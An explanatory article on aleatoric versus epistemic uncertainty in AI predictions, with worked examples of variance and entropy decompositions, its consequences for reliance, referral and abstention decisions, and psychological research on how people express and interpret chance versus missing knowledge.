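# Telling users whether an AI's uncertainty comes from chance or from missing knowledge

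## What the two kinds of uncertainty are

An AI system that values houses will often return a range instead of a single price. Suppose it values a city house at 300,000 to 500,000 dollars. The range may be wide because similar houses sell at very different prices, since buyers differ and the system's records list the bedrooms but not the view from the kitchen. Or it may be wide because the system learned mostly from rural sales and its training data include hardly any houses like this one. The range looks the same either way. *Balancing the Unknown* (Holstein, Böcking and colleagues, 2025) gives a human example, in which an aunt who sells rural homes quotes a broad price range for a luxury house in town. Her range may be broad because of the market or because of her own inexperience.

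The spread of prices in the market is *aleatoric* uncertainty (from *alea*, Latin for a game of dice; psychologists write "aleatory"). It comes from variation in the outcome, and more examples of the same kind would not remove it. The shortage of comparable houses produces *epistemic* uncertainty, which comes from what a model or a person does not know. More data or a better model could reduce it. Most predictions involve both kinds, which together make up *total* uncertainty. A system could tell its users which kind dominates, but it is an open question whether this would improve their decisions, and only a handful of experiments bear on it.

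*Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Hüllermeier and Waegeman, 2019) compares the question of whether a coin will land heads or tails with the question of whether the Swahili word *kichwa* means head or tail. Someone who speaks no Swahili may be equally unsure about both, but a dictionary would settle the question about the word, and nothing comparable exists for the coin. *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes what we *can't know*, which generally lies in the future, from what we *don't know* but could in principle establish. A single coin toss can involve both. Before the toss, the result is a matter of chance. Once the coin has landed under somebody's hand, the result is a fact that nobody has looked at yet, though the sensible probability of heads is still one half.

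The two ideas are older than machine learning. *Sources of Uncertainty in Supervised Machine Learning* (2023) traces them to two interpretations of probability, as the stable frequency of an event and as a degree of belief. Risk modellers later used the two terms to split the uncertainty of a single prediction into parts, and machine learning researchers adopted this usage in the 2010s.

### The line moves with the model

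These definitions distinguish the two kinds of uncertainty by what could reduce them. Giving the valuation system ten thousand more sales, each described by bedrooms and floor area, reduces the epistemic part. The aleatoric part stays the same, because houses with the same number of bedrooms and the same floor area still sell for different prices. Adding the view as a variable reduces the aleatoric part too, because the view explains some of the price variation that looked like chance. Holstein and colleagues therefore say that aleatoric uncertainty is unaffected by more examples only when the set of variables is fixed.

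Hüllermeier and Waegeman describe two classes of points that overlap along one axis but separate cleanly once the analyst adds a second variable. The added variable lowers aleatoric uncertainty but raises epistemic uncertainty, because a model that uses it is harder to fit and needs more data.

In *Aleatory or epistemic?*, written for engineers who assess the reliability of structures, Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen (2009) call an uncertainty epistemic if the modeller sees a way to reduce it by gathering data or refining the model, and aleatory if the modeller foresees no way to do so. The category therefore depends on a choice by whoever built the model, and two competent people may classify the same uncertainty differently. Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen write that the terms are unambiguous only "within the confines of a model of analysis", a phrase Hüllermeier and Waegeman quote in agreement.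 Gillis and Trappenberg (2026), in *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning*, take the same view of neural networks and call the split "a modeling convention".

Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen still consider the distinction useful. Sorting uncertainties within a model makes clear which of them further work could reduce. Epistemic uncertainty can also make random events depend on one another, and an analyst who has mislabelled it may miss that dependence. For users, a label such as "due to chance" means chance given the variables that this system uses. A user who has stood in the kitchen may know something that the model treats as noise.

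The estimate of chance is also uncertain. *Aleatory and epistemic uncertainty in reliability analysis* (Li et al., 2026) gives the example of wind pressing on a building. The wind is random, but engineers estimate its statistics from limited historical records, so their model of the randomness improves as the records grow.

### Splitting the total

A standard neural network outputs a probability, or a mean and a spread. Hüllermeier and Waegeman note that this output captures aleatoric uncertainty but does not show how far to trust the numbers themselves. To measure epistemic uncertainty as well, developers compare many models that all fit the training data reasonably well. They may train the same network several times from different starting points (an ensemble), or treat the network's internal weights as uncertain and sample them (a Bayesian neural network). They use the amount of disagreement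 among the models' predictions as the measure of epistemic uncertainty, because the models disagree where the data leave the answer open.

Depeweg, Hernández-Lobato and colleagues (2017), in *Decomposition of Uncertainty in Bayesian Deep Learning for Efficient and Risk-sensitive Learning*, set out the two standard ways of doing the sum. One uses variance, the average squared distance from the mean, and suits quantities such as prices. With *y* for the outcome, *x* for the input and *w* for the candidate model:

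$$\mathrm{Var}[y\mid x]=\mathbb{E}_w\big[\mathrm{Var}(y\mid x,w)\big]+\mathrm{Var}_w\big(\mathbb{E}[y\mid x,w]\big)$$

Total variance is the mean of the variances plus the variance of the means. The first term is the aleatoric part, which measures the scatter of prices that each candidate predicts, averaged over the candidates. The second is the epistemic part, which measures how far apart the candidates' central estimates lie.

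If two candidates both give the city house a mean price of 400,000 dollars with a standard deviation (the square root of the variance) of 50,000, the total standard deviation is 50,000 and all of it is aleatoric. If instead one candidate gives a mean of 360,000 and the other 440,000, each with a standard deviation of 30,000, the split changes. With prices in thousands of dollars, the mean of the variances is 900 and the variance of the means is 1,600, for a total of 2,500. The total standard deviation is still 50,000, but 64% of the variance is epistemic.

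The dependence that Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen warned about appears when somebody buys ten such houses. If the errors are purely aleatoric and independent, they largely cancel, and the average price of the ten has a standard deviation of about 16,000 dollars. If one gap in the training data shifts all ten valuations by the same amount, only the 30,000-dollar part largely cancels, and the standard deviation of the average is about 41,000 dollars.

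For yes/no questions and other choices among categories the usual measure is entropy, which counts uncertainty in bits. A fair coin toss carries 1 bit and a certainty carries none. If *p* is the probability of "yes", the entropy is

$$H(p)=-p\log_2 p-(1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

and the total splits like this:

$$H[y\mid x]=\mathbb{E}_w\big[H[y\mid x,w]\big]+I(y;w\mid x)$$

The expected entropy across the candidate models is the aleatoric part. The last term, the mutual information between the outcome and the model, is the epistemic part. It measures how much an observer would learn, on average, about which candidate is right by seeing the true answer. Depeweg and colleagues tested this version on artificial data with uneven noise and some sparsely sampled regions. The epistemic estimate rose in those regions, while the total uncertainty did not distinguish them from the rest.

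### Two models, one "50%"

Suppose two equally credible models estimate the probability that the house will sell within a month. If both give 50%, their average is 50% and the total entropy is 1 bit. Each model alone also has an entropy of 1 bit, so all the uncertainty is aleatoric. If one gives 90% and the other 10%, the average and total entropy are the same, but each model alone has an entropy of only about 0.47 bits. The remaining 0.53 bits are epistemic.

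Mutual information gives the same 0.53 directly. If the house sells, the model that gave 90% becomes nine times as credible as the other, and an observer's uncertainty about which model to believe falls from 1 bit to 0.47, a drop of 0.53 bits. If both models had given 50%, the observer would have learned nothing about them from the sale.

| The two models give | Average on display | Total (bits) | Aleatoric (bits) | Epistemic (bits) |
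|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% and 50% | 50% | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 90% and 10% | 50% | 1 | 0.47 | 0.53 |
| 100% and 0% | 50% | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The display reads "50%" in all three rows. Hüllermeier and Waegeman illustrate this with two coins, one known to be fair and one whose bias is completely unknown. Both get a probability of one half, because averaging over the possible models hides the epistemic uncertainty.

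The two shares also depend on the formula. *Label-wise Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification* (2024) gives the variance version for a yes/no outcome. If θ is a model's probability of "yes", the aleatoric part is the average of θ(1−θ) and the epistemic part is the variance of θ. For the models at 90% and 10%, the aleatoric part is 0.09 and the epistemic part is 0.16. The epistemic share is therefore 64% by variance, compared with 53% by entropy, and both figures are correct.

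For prices, the two measures can give conflicting results. Suppose one model predicts that the house will sell for either 350,000 or 450,000 dollars and nothing in between, while another predicts a single peak around 400,000 with the same standard deviation. The means are equal, so the variance formula gives zero epistemic uncertainty, even though the models disagree about whether 400,000 is a likely price. Mutual information depends on the whole shape of each prediction and, as *A Mutual Information Lower Bound for Multimodal Regression Active Learning* (2026) notes, detects this kind of disagreement.

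Both formulas compare only the candidates in the pool. Hüllermeier and Waegeman divide epistemic uncertainty into doubt about which model of a given type fits best and doubt about whether that type is right at all, and they concede that common practice ignores the second. Ten networks that share a wrong assumption will agree, so the computed epistemic part will be small. The estimates can fail even within the pool. *An Isotropic Approach to Efficient Uncertainty Quantification with Gradient Norms* (2026) cites work in which their performance was near-random.

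### Displays, reliance and deferral

The simplest display is one combined figure, such as "50%" or a prediction interval (a range that should contain the outcome with a stated probability). It doesn't show whether the uncertainty comes from chance or from missing knowledge.

A designer can put a label beside the same interval to name the source of the uncertainty. Holstein and colleagues used "data uncertainty" for the aleatoric kind and "knowledge uncertainty" for the epistemic kind, because the technical terms are hard for lay readers. "Data uncertainty" is an awkward name, since a shortage of data causes the epistemic kind. A single label also names only one source when there is usually a mixture of both. The house with 64% of its variance in the epistemic part would presumably be labeled "knowledge uncertainty", and users wouldn't see that the other 36% was aleatoric.

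A decomposed display shows a separate level for each kind of uncertainty. This keeps the mixture visible, but users may misjudge the total. Variances come in squared units, so Depeweg and colleagues suggest taking square roots to return to ordinary units, and the resulting standard deviations do not add up. The house has an aleatoric standard deviation of 30,000 dollars and an epistemic one of 40,000, which gives a total of 50,000, not the 70,000 a user would get by adding the two bars.

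Finally, a system can use a plain sentence, such as "houses like this one sell at very different prices" or "my training data contain few houses like this one". Van der Bles and colleagues treat numbers, pictures and words as distinct formats, each of which may affect how an audience receives the message. A sentence like these doesn't show how large the uncertainty is, but readers can understand it without knowing statistics, and a designer can add it to any of the other displays.

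Testing these displays requires some measure of what people do with advice. *Reliance*, as Holstein and colleagues define it, is the observable action of following AI advice. In yes/no tasks experimenters count how often users agree with the system, or how often they switch to its answer. For numerical estimates they ask for a first guess, show the advice, allow a revision, and compute the *weight of advice*:

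$$\text{weight of advice}=\frac{\text{revised estimate}-\text{first estimate}}{\text{AI's estimate}-\text{first estimate}}$$

A user who guesses 300,000 dollars, sees an AI estimate of 400,000 and settles on 350,000 has moved half the distance, so the weight is 0.5. A weight of 0 means the user kept the original guess, and 1 means the user adopted the AI's figure. When the AI gives a range, Holstein and colleagues use its midpoint as the estimate. The weight measures how far the user moved, not whether the guess improved, so a user who adopts a badly wrong price still scores 1. *Appropriate reliance* is a stricter notion that means following advice when, and only when, it is better than one's own judgment. To assess it, an experimenter must also know the house's actual sale price.

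*Deferral* means passing the decision to someone else. A user may hand it to the AI, the AI may hand it to the user, or either may send it to a specialist. In *abstention*, the system gives no recommendation. Gillis and Trappenberg explain that a model with this "reject option" answers fewer cases in exchange for higher accuracy on those it does answer. Developers usually build it by setting a threshold on an uncertainty score, which may measure total uncertainty or only one part of it. The distinction between the two kinds of uncertainty matters for that choice. Hüllermeier and Waegeman grant that the source of uncertainty might not matter to an agent that must answer at once. They base their case for distinguishing the two kinds on situations where the agent can refuse to answer, wait, or gather more information.

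## When the source of uncertainty should change a decision

A label that names the source of uncertainty helps only if it gives the user reason to act differently, which depends on the user's options. Some users must choose at once, while others can look for more information, refer the case to a specialist, or average the AI's estimate with their own. Decision theory gives fairly definite answers for these situations, which provide a standard for judging what people did in the experiments. Worked examples without a citation are original calculations with invented figures.

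### A choice that cannot wait

A homeowner must decide today whether to borrow money for her next house. If she borrows, she gains $10,000 if her old house sells within a month and loses $6,000 if it doesn't. If two equally credible models both put the chance of a sale at 50%, borrowing is worth $2,000 on average. If instead one model puts the chance at 90% and the other at 10%, borrowing is worth $8,400 under the first model and −$4,400 under the second, and the average is still $2,000.

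The same holds for any choice of this type. With *g*(*a*, *y*) for the gain from action *a* when the outcome is *y*:

$$\mathbb{E}_w\Big[\sum_y g(a,y)\,p(y\mid x,w)\Big]=\sum_y g(a,y)\,\mathbb{E}_w\big[p(y\mid x,w)\big]$$

The left side computes the expected gain under each model and then averages over the models, while the right side averages the probabilities first. The two sides are always equal, so an owner who wants the highest expected gain needs only the combined probability, and a label should not change her decision. Hüllermeier and Waegeman note that Bayesians often use this argument to defend working with a single probability.

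*Uncertainty as a Form of Transparency* (Bhatt, Antorán and colleagues, 2020) applies the same rule to breast cancer diagnosis, assuming that missing a cancer is 100 times as bad as a false alarm. Minimising the expected loss then means reporting cancer whenever its probability exceeds about 1%. A patient with a 2% probability is therefore reported as having cancer, whether the 2% is a well-established frequency or the average of conflicting model predictions.

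The argument assumes that the combined probability can be trusted. *Decision Making Needs Uncertainty Quantification [Lecture Notes]* (2026) presents the probability distribution over possible states as all a decision needs from an observation, but only when the environment is known. It introduces separate tools for unknown environments. Averaging also leaves out doubt about whether any of the models is adequate, which *Decision-making under model misspecification* treats as a separate layer of uncertainty.

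Some people also reject averaging as a decision rule. An owner who judges each action by its worst case across the models will borrow when both models give 50% but decline when they give 90% and 10%, because she considers only the −4,400 expected under the 10% model. Many people similarly dislike unknown odds. This dislike makes the source of uncertainty matter to them even in a forced choice, although the label doesn't raise their expected gain.

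Forced choices are also rarer than the theory suggests. *The Role of Calculi in Uncertain Inference Systems* (2013) calls the pure one-shot decision an idealization that is defensible only under extreme time pressure and in highly specialized settings, perhaps in an emergency room or during surgery.

### Finding out more first

Suppose the owner can wait a week and pay an agent to find out which of the two models is right. If the optimistic model is right, she borrows and gains 8,400 dollars on average. If the pessimistic one is right, she declines and gains nothing. Her expected gain from waiting is 4,200 dollars before the agent's fee, compared with 2,000 if she decides today, so the agent's answer is worth up to 2,200 dollars to her. If both models give 50%, the answer is worth nothing because it wouldn't change her decision.

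But information isn't always valuable when the models disagree. If a quick sale would bring her 60,000 dollars instead of 10,000, borrowing would gain her 600 dollars on average even at 10%. She will borrow no matter what the agent finds, so she shouldn't pay for the search, even though more than half of her uncertainty is epistemic.

Bickford Smith and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty*, build their whole account of uncertainty on this kind of reasoning. They define uncertainty as the loss a person expects after choosing the best available action. With *p* for the person's beliefs about the unknown *z*, and ℓ for the loss:

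$$h[p]=\min_a\,\mathbb{E}_{z\sim p}\big[\ell(a,z)\big]$$

The value of new data is the amount by which they are expected to lower *h*. Under exact Bayesian updating, decision analysts call this the expected value of sample information. There are two standard formulas for splitting uncertainty because *h* depends on the loss. It is the variance when the loss is the squared error of a price estimate, and the entropy when the loss is the logarithmic penalty for a stated probability. Two people with different losses may therefore need different measures of uncertainty for the same prediction.

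Bickford Smith and colleagues add that how much uncertainty can be reduced depends on which data someone can gather. A label such as "My training data contain few houses like this one" describes a gap the developer could fix in a few months, but the owner can't retrain the model by Friday. Conversely, Bhatt and colleagues point out that a more reliable clinical test can lower aleatoric uncertainty, and a doctor may well be able to order one. Users can learn from a label whether more training data would reduce the uncertainty, but they still have to work out what they themselves could find out in time.

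### Sending the case to a specialist

An AI gives each of two patients, A and B, a 50% chance of having a disease. Specialists also do no better than 50% for patient A, but a specialist is right 90% of the time for patient B. A referral takes up time and money worth 0.1 correct decisions.

| | AI right | Specialist right | Cost of referral | Net effect of referral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patient A | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.1 | −0.1 |
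| Patient B | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.1 | +0.3 |

The doctor should refer B and keep A, but the AI reports 50% for both, so she can't distinguish them. Referring both yields a net gain of 0.2 correct decisions, compared with 0.3 if a label lets her refer only B.

The calculation follows a rule from Jitkrittum, Gupta and colleagues (2023), in *When Does Confidence-Based Cascade Deferral Suffice?*. They study cascades, in which a cheap model answers the easy inputs and passes the others to a more expensive one. The best rule passes on an input *x* only when

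$$P(\text{second decider right}\mid x)-P(\text{first decider right}\mid x)>c$$

where *c* is the cost of passing it on. Developers more often use the first model's confidence alone. Jitkrittum and colleagues show that this works perfectly well if the second decider is equally accurate on every input, since low confidence then always means a large gain from a second opinion. It can fail when some training labels are random noise, because the first model is unsure about those inputs and the second does no better. It can also fail when the second decider is good at only some types of case.

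The benefit of a perfect label depends on the mix of patients. If a share *q* of the uncertain patients resemble B and the rest resemble A, a doctor with the label gains 0.3*q* correct decisions per patient. Without it, she does best to refer everybody when *q* is above 0.25 and nobody when it is below. The label's advantage over that policy peaks at 0.075 correct decisions per patient when *q* = 0.25, and falls to zero as *q* approaches 0 or 1. An experiment in which nearly every uncertain case would benefit from referral therefore can't show much benefit from labels, however well people use them.

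The doctor needs to know whether the specialist will do better, and the label is only a proxy for that. A very rare disease may be as unfamiliar to the specialist as to the AI, and a specialist may order a biopsy that settles what looked like chance to the AI. In some settings, overall confidence may be a good enough guide. Agarwal and Moehring (2025) study human-AI collaboration in fact-checking, and the best policy they find doesn't use the source of the uncertainty. It automates the cases where the AI is confident and gives people the uncertain ones, along with the AI's prediction.

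### Ambiguity rejection and novelty rejection

A system can also apply such a rule itself and abstain. Researchers who study this "reject option" distinguish two kinds of abstention (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021, *Machine Learning with a Reject Option*). *Ambiguity rejection* means abstaining in regions where the model cannot recover the correct relationship between inputs and outcome, for example when two classes overlap. *Novelty rejection* means abstaining on an input that is very different from the training examples, which can occur because no training set covers every situation, a sensor breaks, the world changes, or someone designs an input to fool the model.

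Ambiguity can be epistemic as well as aleatoric. Hendrickx and colleagues include under ambiguity the mistakes that come from a model's own limits. For example, a model that can only draw straight lines will keep making mistakes along a curved boundary however many examples it sees. A better model would avoid those mistakes, so this uncertainty is epistemic. *Classification with Reject Option* (2025) comes close to equating ambiguity with aleatoric uncertainty and novelty with epistemic uncertainty, because it defines ambiguity rejection by an ambiguous label and novelty rejection by a lack of training data.

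The two kinds of rejection also require different methods. A filter placed in front of the model sees only the input, which it can compare with the training data, and developers typically use such filters only to detect novelty. Detecting ambiguity requires access to the model's output or its inner workings. A novelty filter can reject unfamiliar inputs that the model would have got right. Paplhám, Waegeman and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty*, show that the ideal novelty detector depends only on how common an input is outside the training distribution relative to inside it, and not on the size of the model's likely error.

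Franc and Paplhám (2025), in *Epistemic Reject Option Prediction*, compare abstention rules that use the error itself. They split the expected error into an aleatoric part, which even an ideal predictor would have, and an epistemic part, the *regret*, which is the excess over that ideal. In their example, a model learns a straight line from ten noisy points clustered around *x* = 0. The noise variance is 2.66 at *x* = 0 and only 0.1 at *x* = −8, where there are no training points.

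If the model abstains whenever the noise exceeds 1, it abstains at 0 and answers at −8. If it abstains whenever the regret exceeds 1, it answers at 0 and abstains at −8, because ten points are enough to estimate the line near 0 (the epistemic variance there should be roughly 0.3), but extrapolating it to −8 is guesswork. If it abstains whenever the total error exceeds 2, it also abstains at 0, and would still do so after a million more examples, because the noise alone exceeds 2.

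The best rule depends on the purpose. Paplhám and colleagues prove that a system should abstain based on total uncertainty to limit all errors, and based on epistemic uncertainty to limit avoidable ones. To limit both, the best score is a weighted mix that gives epistemic uncertainty at least as much weight as aleatoric. They conclude that researchers must state which decision an epistemic estimate is meant to support. For referral, the epistemic rule fits best when the specialist is close to the ideal predictor, because regret then measures what the referral would gain.

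### Averaging two estimates

Often a user has an estimate of her own and wants to combine it with the AI's. Suppose both are valuing a house. Part of the price is predictable, and the rest is chance that neither can foresee. Let *u* be the variance of the user's error about the predictable part and *e* the variance of the AI's. If both errors are unbiased and independent, and the user puts a weight *w* on the AI, the combined estimate has an error variance of *w*²*e* + (1−*w*)²*u*. This is smallest at

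$$w=\frac{u}{u+e}$$

The chance part does not appear in the formula, because it adds the same amount to the final error whatever weight the user chooses. If she moves from her own estimate to this average, *w* is also her weight of advice.

Suppose prices are measured in thousands of dollars and *u* is 400 (a standard deviation of 20,000 dollars). The AI reports a total variance of 400 for each of two houses, so their intervals are equally wide. For the first house, 300 of the 400 comes from chance, so *e* is 100 and the best weight is 0.80. For the second, only 100 comes from chance, so *e* is 300 and the best weight is 0.57. A user who treats the whole interval as the AI's error will choose a weight of 0.50 for both houses and trust the AI too little, especially when most of the variance comes from chance.

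A rational user should therefore rely more on the AI when a label attributes the uncertainty mostly to chance, but doing so improves accuracy only slightly. If the two types of house are equally common, the best single weight for a user without labels is 0.67. Using labels perfectly lowers her typical (root-mean-square) error from about $18,260 to $18,050. An experiment with a few hundred participants could detect a change in weight from 0.57 to 0.80 but might not detect such a small improvement in accuracy.

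The numbers change if the user's and the AI's errors are correlated, for instance because both learned from the same past sales. With a correlation of 0.5, the best weights become 1.00 and 0.64, and the user's own estimate adds nothing for the house where chance dominates. People seem to overlook this correlation. A 2023 post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, *Against human-AI collaboration*, quotes a working paper in which Nikhil Agarwal and colleagues found that radiologists did not account for the correlation between their own information and the AI's, and also partially underweighted the AI's information. Agarwal and Moehring likewise found that people respond too little to AI, mainly because they overrate the precision of their own judgment, which amounts to setting *u* too low in the formula.

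### When the user can see what the model cannot

The advice to rely more on the AI when chance dominates assumes that the user can't predict the chance part either. Suppose the 300 that the model attributes to chance comes entirely from the view from the kitchen, which the user has seen. Her estimate takes the view into account, and its error variance is still 400. From her position, the AI's error variance is 100 + 300 = 400, so the best weight on its estimate falls from 0.80 to 0.50. That is lower than the 0.57 for the house where missing knowledge dominates, if she has no special information about that house. If she follows the label, she will rely more on the AI for the house where her own knowledge is more useful.

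Averaging is a poor method here because it gives too little weight to her better knowledge of the view. She could instead take the AI's figure and adjust it only for the view. If the error in her valuation of the view is independent and has a variance of 50, the adjusted estimate has an error variance of 150, compared with 200 for the best average. *Eliciting Human Judgment for Prediction Algorithms* proposes asking people for this kind of adjustment instead of a complete forecast, and proves in simplified models that asking for the adjustment works better because human judgment contains random error.

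In *Human-Algorithm Collaboration with Private Information*, participants predicted demand for 20 products after seeing an algorithm's predictions. Without prompting, they tended to give those predictions the same weight whether or not they had information the algorithm lacked, which raised their prediction error by 20% to 61%. In a second experiment, showing people which features the algorithm used cut the error by 25%. In a third, an intervention that steered them away from averaging and towards adjusting only for their private information cut it by 34%. These reductions are far larger than the one in the averaging example, which was about 1%, though the tasks differ. They suggest that a label such as "due to chance" would be more useful with a list of the variables the model has.

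### Uncertainty as transparency

Displaying uncertainty may also serve purposes other than improving decisions. Bhatt and colleagues argue that uncertainty estimates are a form of transparency, alongside explanations of how a model works, and that they can help people judge when to trust a prediction and help developers find unfairness. In their cancer example, the model makes more errors on young patients because the training data include few of them. Developers who saw high epistemic uncertainty for this group would know to collect more data on it.

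There is a strong case for separating the two sources in that example, because total uncertainty would not distinguish a shortage of young patients from an unreliable test. But the separation directly benefits developers, who can collect the data. For a doctor who must decide now, Bhatt and colleagues' own decision rule uses only the combined probabilities. They also insist on calibration, meaning that stated probabilities match actual frequencies, because a badly calibrated estimate misinforms people. They acknowledge that, as far as they knew, empirical understanding of how decision-makers use aleatoric as opposed to epistemic uncertainty was limited.

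## How people tell the random from the unknown

A label that names the source of an AI's uncertainty can only work if users have some sense of the difference between chance and missing knowledge. Psychologists were studying whether people have that sense long before AI systems displayed such labels. In a 1982 essay, *Variants of Uncertainty*, Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky distinguished *internal* uncertainty, which people attribute to their own state of mind, as when a student wonders whether she got a trivia question right, from *external* uncertainty, which they attribute to the world, as when a fan wonders whether the home team will win. The fan can think about his uncertainty in two ways. *Singular* reasoning starts from the case at hand, such as how the two teams match up today, while *distributional* reasoning starts from a class of similar cases, such as how often this team has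 beaten this opponent.

Fox and Ülkümen (2011), in *Distinguishing Two Dimensions of Uncertainty*, regrouped these categories. They count internal uncertainty and singular reasoning about the world as epistemic, because in both cases people treat the answer as something they could know. They count distributional reasoning as aleatory, because people treat the outcome as random. Their example is the 2011 raid on a compound in Pakistan where American intelligence suspected Osama bin Laden was living. Whether bin Laden was there was a matter of fact, but nobody could confirm it, and Barack Obama called it "a 55/45 situation." He also knew that a complicated operation can fail through bad luck, so the same plan might work one night and not another.

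Even small children seem to act on the difference between chance and missing knowledge. Fox and Ülkümen describe an experiment by Robinson and colleagues (2006) in which children aged four to six used trays to predict whether an orange or a green block would come out of a bag. If nobody had drawn the block yet, most children put one tray under the orange door and one under the green. If the experimenter had already drawn the block and hidden it, most made their best guess and put out only one tray.

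Fox and Ülkümen's more contentious claim is that people have separate intuitions about how knowable and how random an event is, rather than placing it on one scale between the two. People see most events as a mixture of both. A football result seems partly knowable, because one team is stronger, and partly random, because of the weather and the players' moods.

Psychologists use "epistemic" slightly differently from machine learning researchers, who use it for what a system doesn't know. When people rate an event as highly epistemic, they mean that the answer is something a person could know, regardless of how much they know about it themselves.

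### Rating events as knowable and random

Fox, Ülkümen and three colleagues built a questionnaire, the Epistemic-Aleatory Rating Scale, to measure the two intuitions. Respondents read a description of an event and rate ten statements about it from 1 (not at all) to 7 (very much). Some statements are about knowability, such as that the event "is in principle knowable in advance", and others are about chance, such as that it "is something that has an element of randomness". Averaging the ratings within each group gives a knowability score and a randomness score.

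Ülkümen, Fox and Malle (2016), in *Two Dimensions of Subjective Uncertainty*, had 154 students at the University of Southern California rate events from a pool of twenty. Four of the averages give an idea of how the scale behaves:

| Event | Random (1–7) | Knowable (1–7) |
|---|---|---|
| I will take part in this subject pool again this semester | 2.85 | 5.10 |
| The high in downtown Los Angeles will be at least 65 degrees next Tuesday | 4.86 | 5.17 |
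| Intelligent life exists on other planets | 4.18 | 3.88 |
| I will get married by the time I am 30 | 5.70 | 3.15 |

The temperature scores high on both, which fits the idea of a mixture. The students rated the question of life on other planets as slightly more random than knowable, though a philosopher would call the uncertainty purely epistemic, because such life either exists or doesn't. In everyday life, people don't necessarily draw the line between the two kinds of uncertainty where a statistician would, and a user might well read "due to chance" as "nobody can find out".

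### "I am 80% sure" and "there is an 80% chance"

Ülkümen and colleagues asked whether the two intuitions show up in ordinary speech. They contrasted *confidence statements*, such as "I am 80% sure", with *likelihood statements*, such as "I think there is an 80% chance". They hypothesized that speakers use confidence statements for uncertainty that seems knowable and likelihood statements for uncertainty that seems random, and that listeners notice the choice.

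They first searched every *New York Times* article published in 2008 and 2009 for statements in which somebody expressed uncertainty about a real event. They found 361 confidence statements, which used words such as "sure", "confident" or "certain", and 604 likelihood statements, which used words such as "chance", "likely" or "probability". Two coders who didn't know the hypothesis classified each statement by who was speaking, what the event was and what the prediction was based on.

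Writers and speakers used likelihood statements for 94% of predictions based on calculation or logic (only 33 statements), 79% of those based on trends or facts, and 51% of those based on intuition or no stated source. They also used them more for events they couldn't control (69%) than for events they could influence (21%), and more for future events (71%) than for past ones (45%).

The difference between past and future events is the most important one for the theory, because a past event is the clearest case of something knowable. That difference disappeared once Ülkümen and colleagues controlled for the other variables. It may have been accounted for by one of them, the coders' overall impression of whether the uncertainty lay in the speaker's mind or in the world. A more important limit for AI is that the researchers left out every statement that came from a machine or a prediction algorithm,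 so the corpus shows only how people talk about their own uncertainty and each other's.

For each of ten events, the 154 students who rated events also picked the more natural of two sentences, "I am ___% sure" or "I think there is an ___% chance", and filled in the number. Overall, they chose each sentence almost exactly half the time. A one-point rise in the knowability rating was associated with an increase of about 3 percentage points in choices of "sure", and a one-point rise in the randomness rating with a decrease of about 2 points. Both associations were statistically significant but small.

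The event's perceived probability made a more visible difference. Students who chose "sure" filled in 75% on average, while those who chose "chance" filled in 53%. Students also preferred "sure" for events in their own lives. In a follow-up with 40 students, this preference was stronger among those who generally believed that they controlled what happened to them. So besides marking knowability, "sure" tends to go with high probabilities and a feeling of control.

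#### What listeners infer

A display affects readers only through how they interpret it, so the experiment on listeners is closer to the problem of AI labels. Ülkümen and colleagues gave 128 students ten pairs of speakers who expressed the same probability for the same event, one using "sure" and the other "chance". Participants had to say which speaker was more likely to have had a given thought. In one pair, Derek was 90% sure that Chip had worn a vest last week, while Lyle thought there was a 90% chance. Participants judged which of them was more likely to have seen Chip that week and which was more likely to be thinking about how often Chip wears vests.

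On this item, 92% of participants gave the predicted answer, that Derek had seen Chip. Participants matched an average of 7.8 of the ten items as predicted, compared with the 5 expected from guessing. These figures cover the 105 students who never assigned both thoughts to the same speaker, but the pattern in the full group was the same. Participants gave the predicted answer less often on the item most like AI advice, in which one doctor was 80% sure of a diagnosis of Crohn's disease and another saw an 80% chance of it. Only 62% matched the first doctor with the reasoning about this patient's symptoms and the second with the reasoning about earlier patients.

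Participants also saw both wordings side by side, which encourages people to look for a difference. Someone who reads a single forecast has nothing to compare it with, and the experiment doesn't show that they would infer anything from the word "sure".

#### What the wording does to thinking

Two further experiments tested the reverse, whether the wording changes what people think about. In the first, 374 online participants completed sentences such as "I am 60% sure that" and "I think there is a 60% chance that" with any event that sounded natural, then rated their own events for knowability and randomness. Participants rated events that followed a confidence statement higher on knowability relative to randomness, by 0.45 points on the scale. Two judges who didn't know how the sentences had begun found a larger gap of 0.80. Even so, the wording and all the other variables in the analysis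 together accounted for only 3% of the variation in participants' ratings and 5% in the judges'.

In the second experiment, 299 students at the University of California, Los Angeles, estimated whether a friend called Tom had been wearing a cap the day before. One clue was a memory of seeing him in a lecture, with either a vague sense or a definite impression that he had a cap on. The other was how often he wore one, either a few times a week or almost every day. Half of the students completed "I am ___% sure" and half completed "I'd say there is a ___% chance".

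The two groups gave similar estimates on average, but they used the clues differently. Strengthening the memory raised the estimate more in the "sure" group, and strengthening the habit raised it more in the "chance" group. Each of these shifts accounted for 3 to 4% of the variation in estimates, whereas the habit clue by itself accounted for about 20%. In experiments on AI advice, participants often give a first estimate before they see the system's, and they may draw on different evidence when asked "how sure are you?" than when asked "what are the chances?".

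The wording may also affect whether people follow advice. In then-unpublished work, Ülkümen and colleagues found that most respondents would rather submit an essay to a journal whose editor was "80% sure" of accepting it than to one whose editor said there was "an 80% chance". The preference shrank when the speakers were mail clerks. Presumably people take "sure" to reflect the speaker's own judgment, and an editor's judgment is more informative than a clerk's. In related work, participants said that an executive who was "70% sure" sales would rise was more likely to be promoted if right, and fired if wrong, than one who said there was a "70% chance".

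### "I am uncertain" and "it is uncertain"

English speakers can also mark uncertainty by choosing between "I" and "it". Løhre and Teigen (2016), in *There is a 60% probability, but I am 70% certain*, compared sentences such as "I am 70% certain" with "It is 70% certain" and "There is a 70% probability" in five experiments. They concluded that people hear the "I" sentences as personal views for which the speaker is accountable, and the impersonal ones as more objective and reliable. In one scenario, participants thought a probability of 60% was enough to recommend a new treatment to a patient if the sentence was impersonal, but they wanted about 69% if it began with "I".

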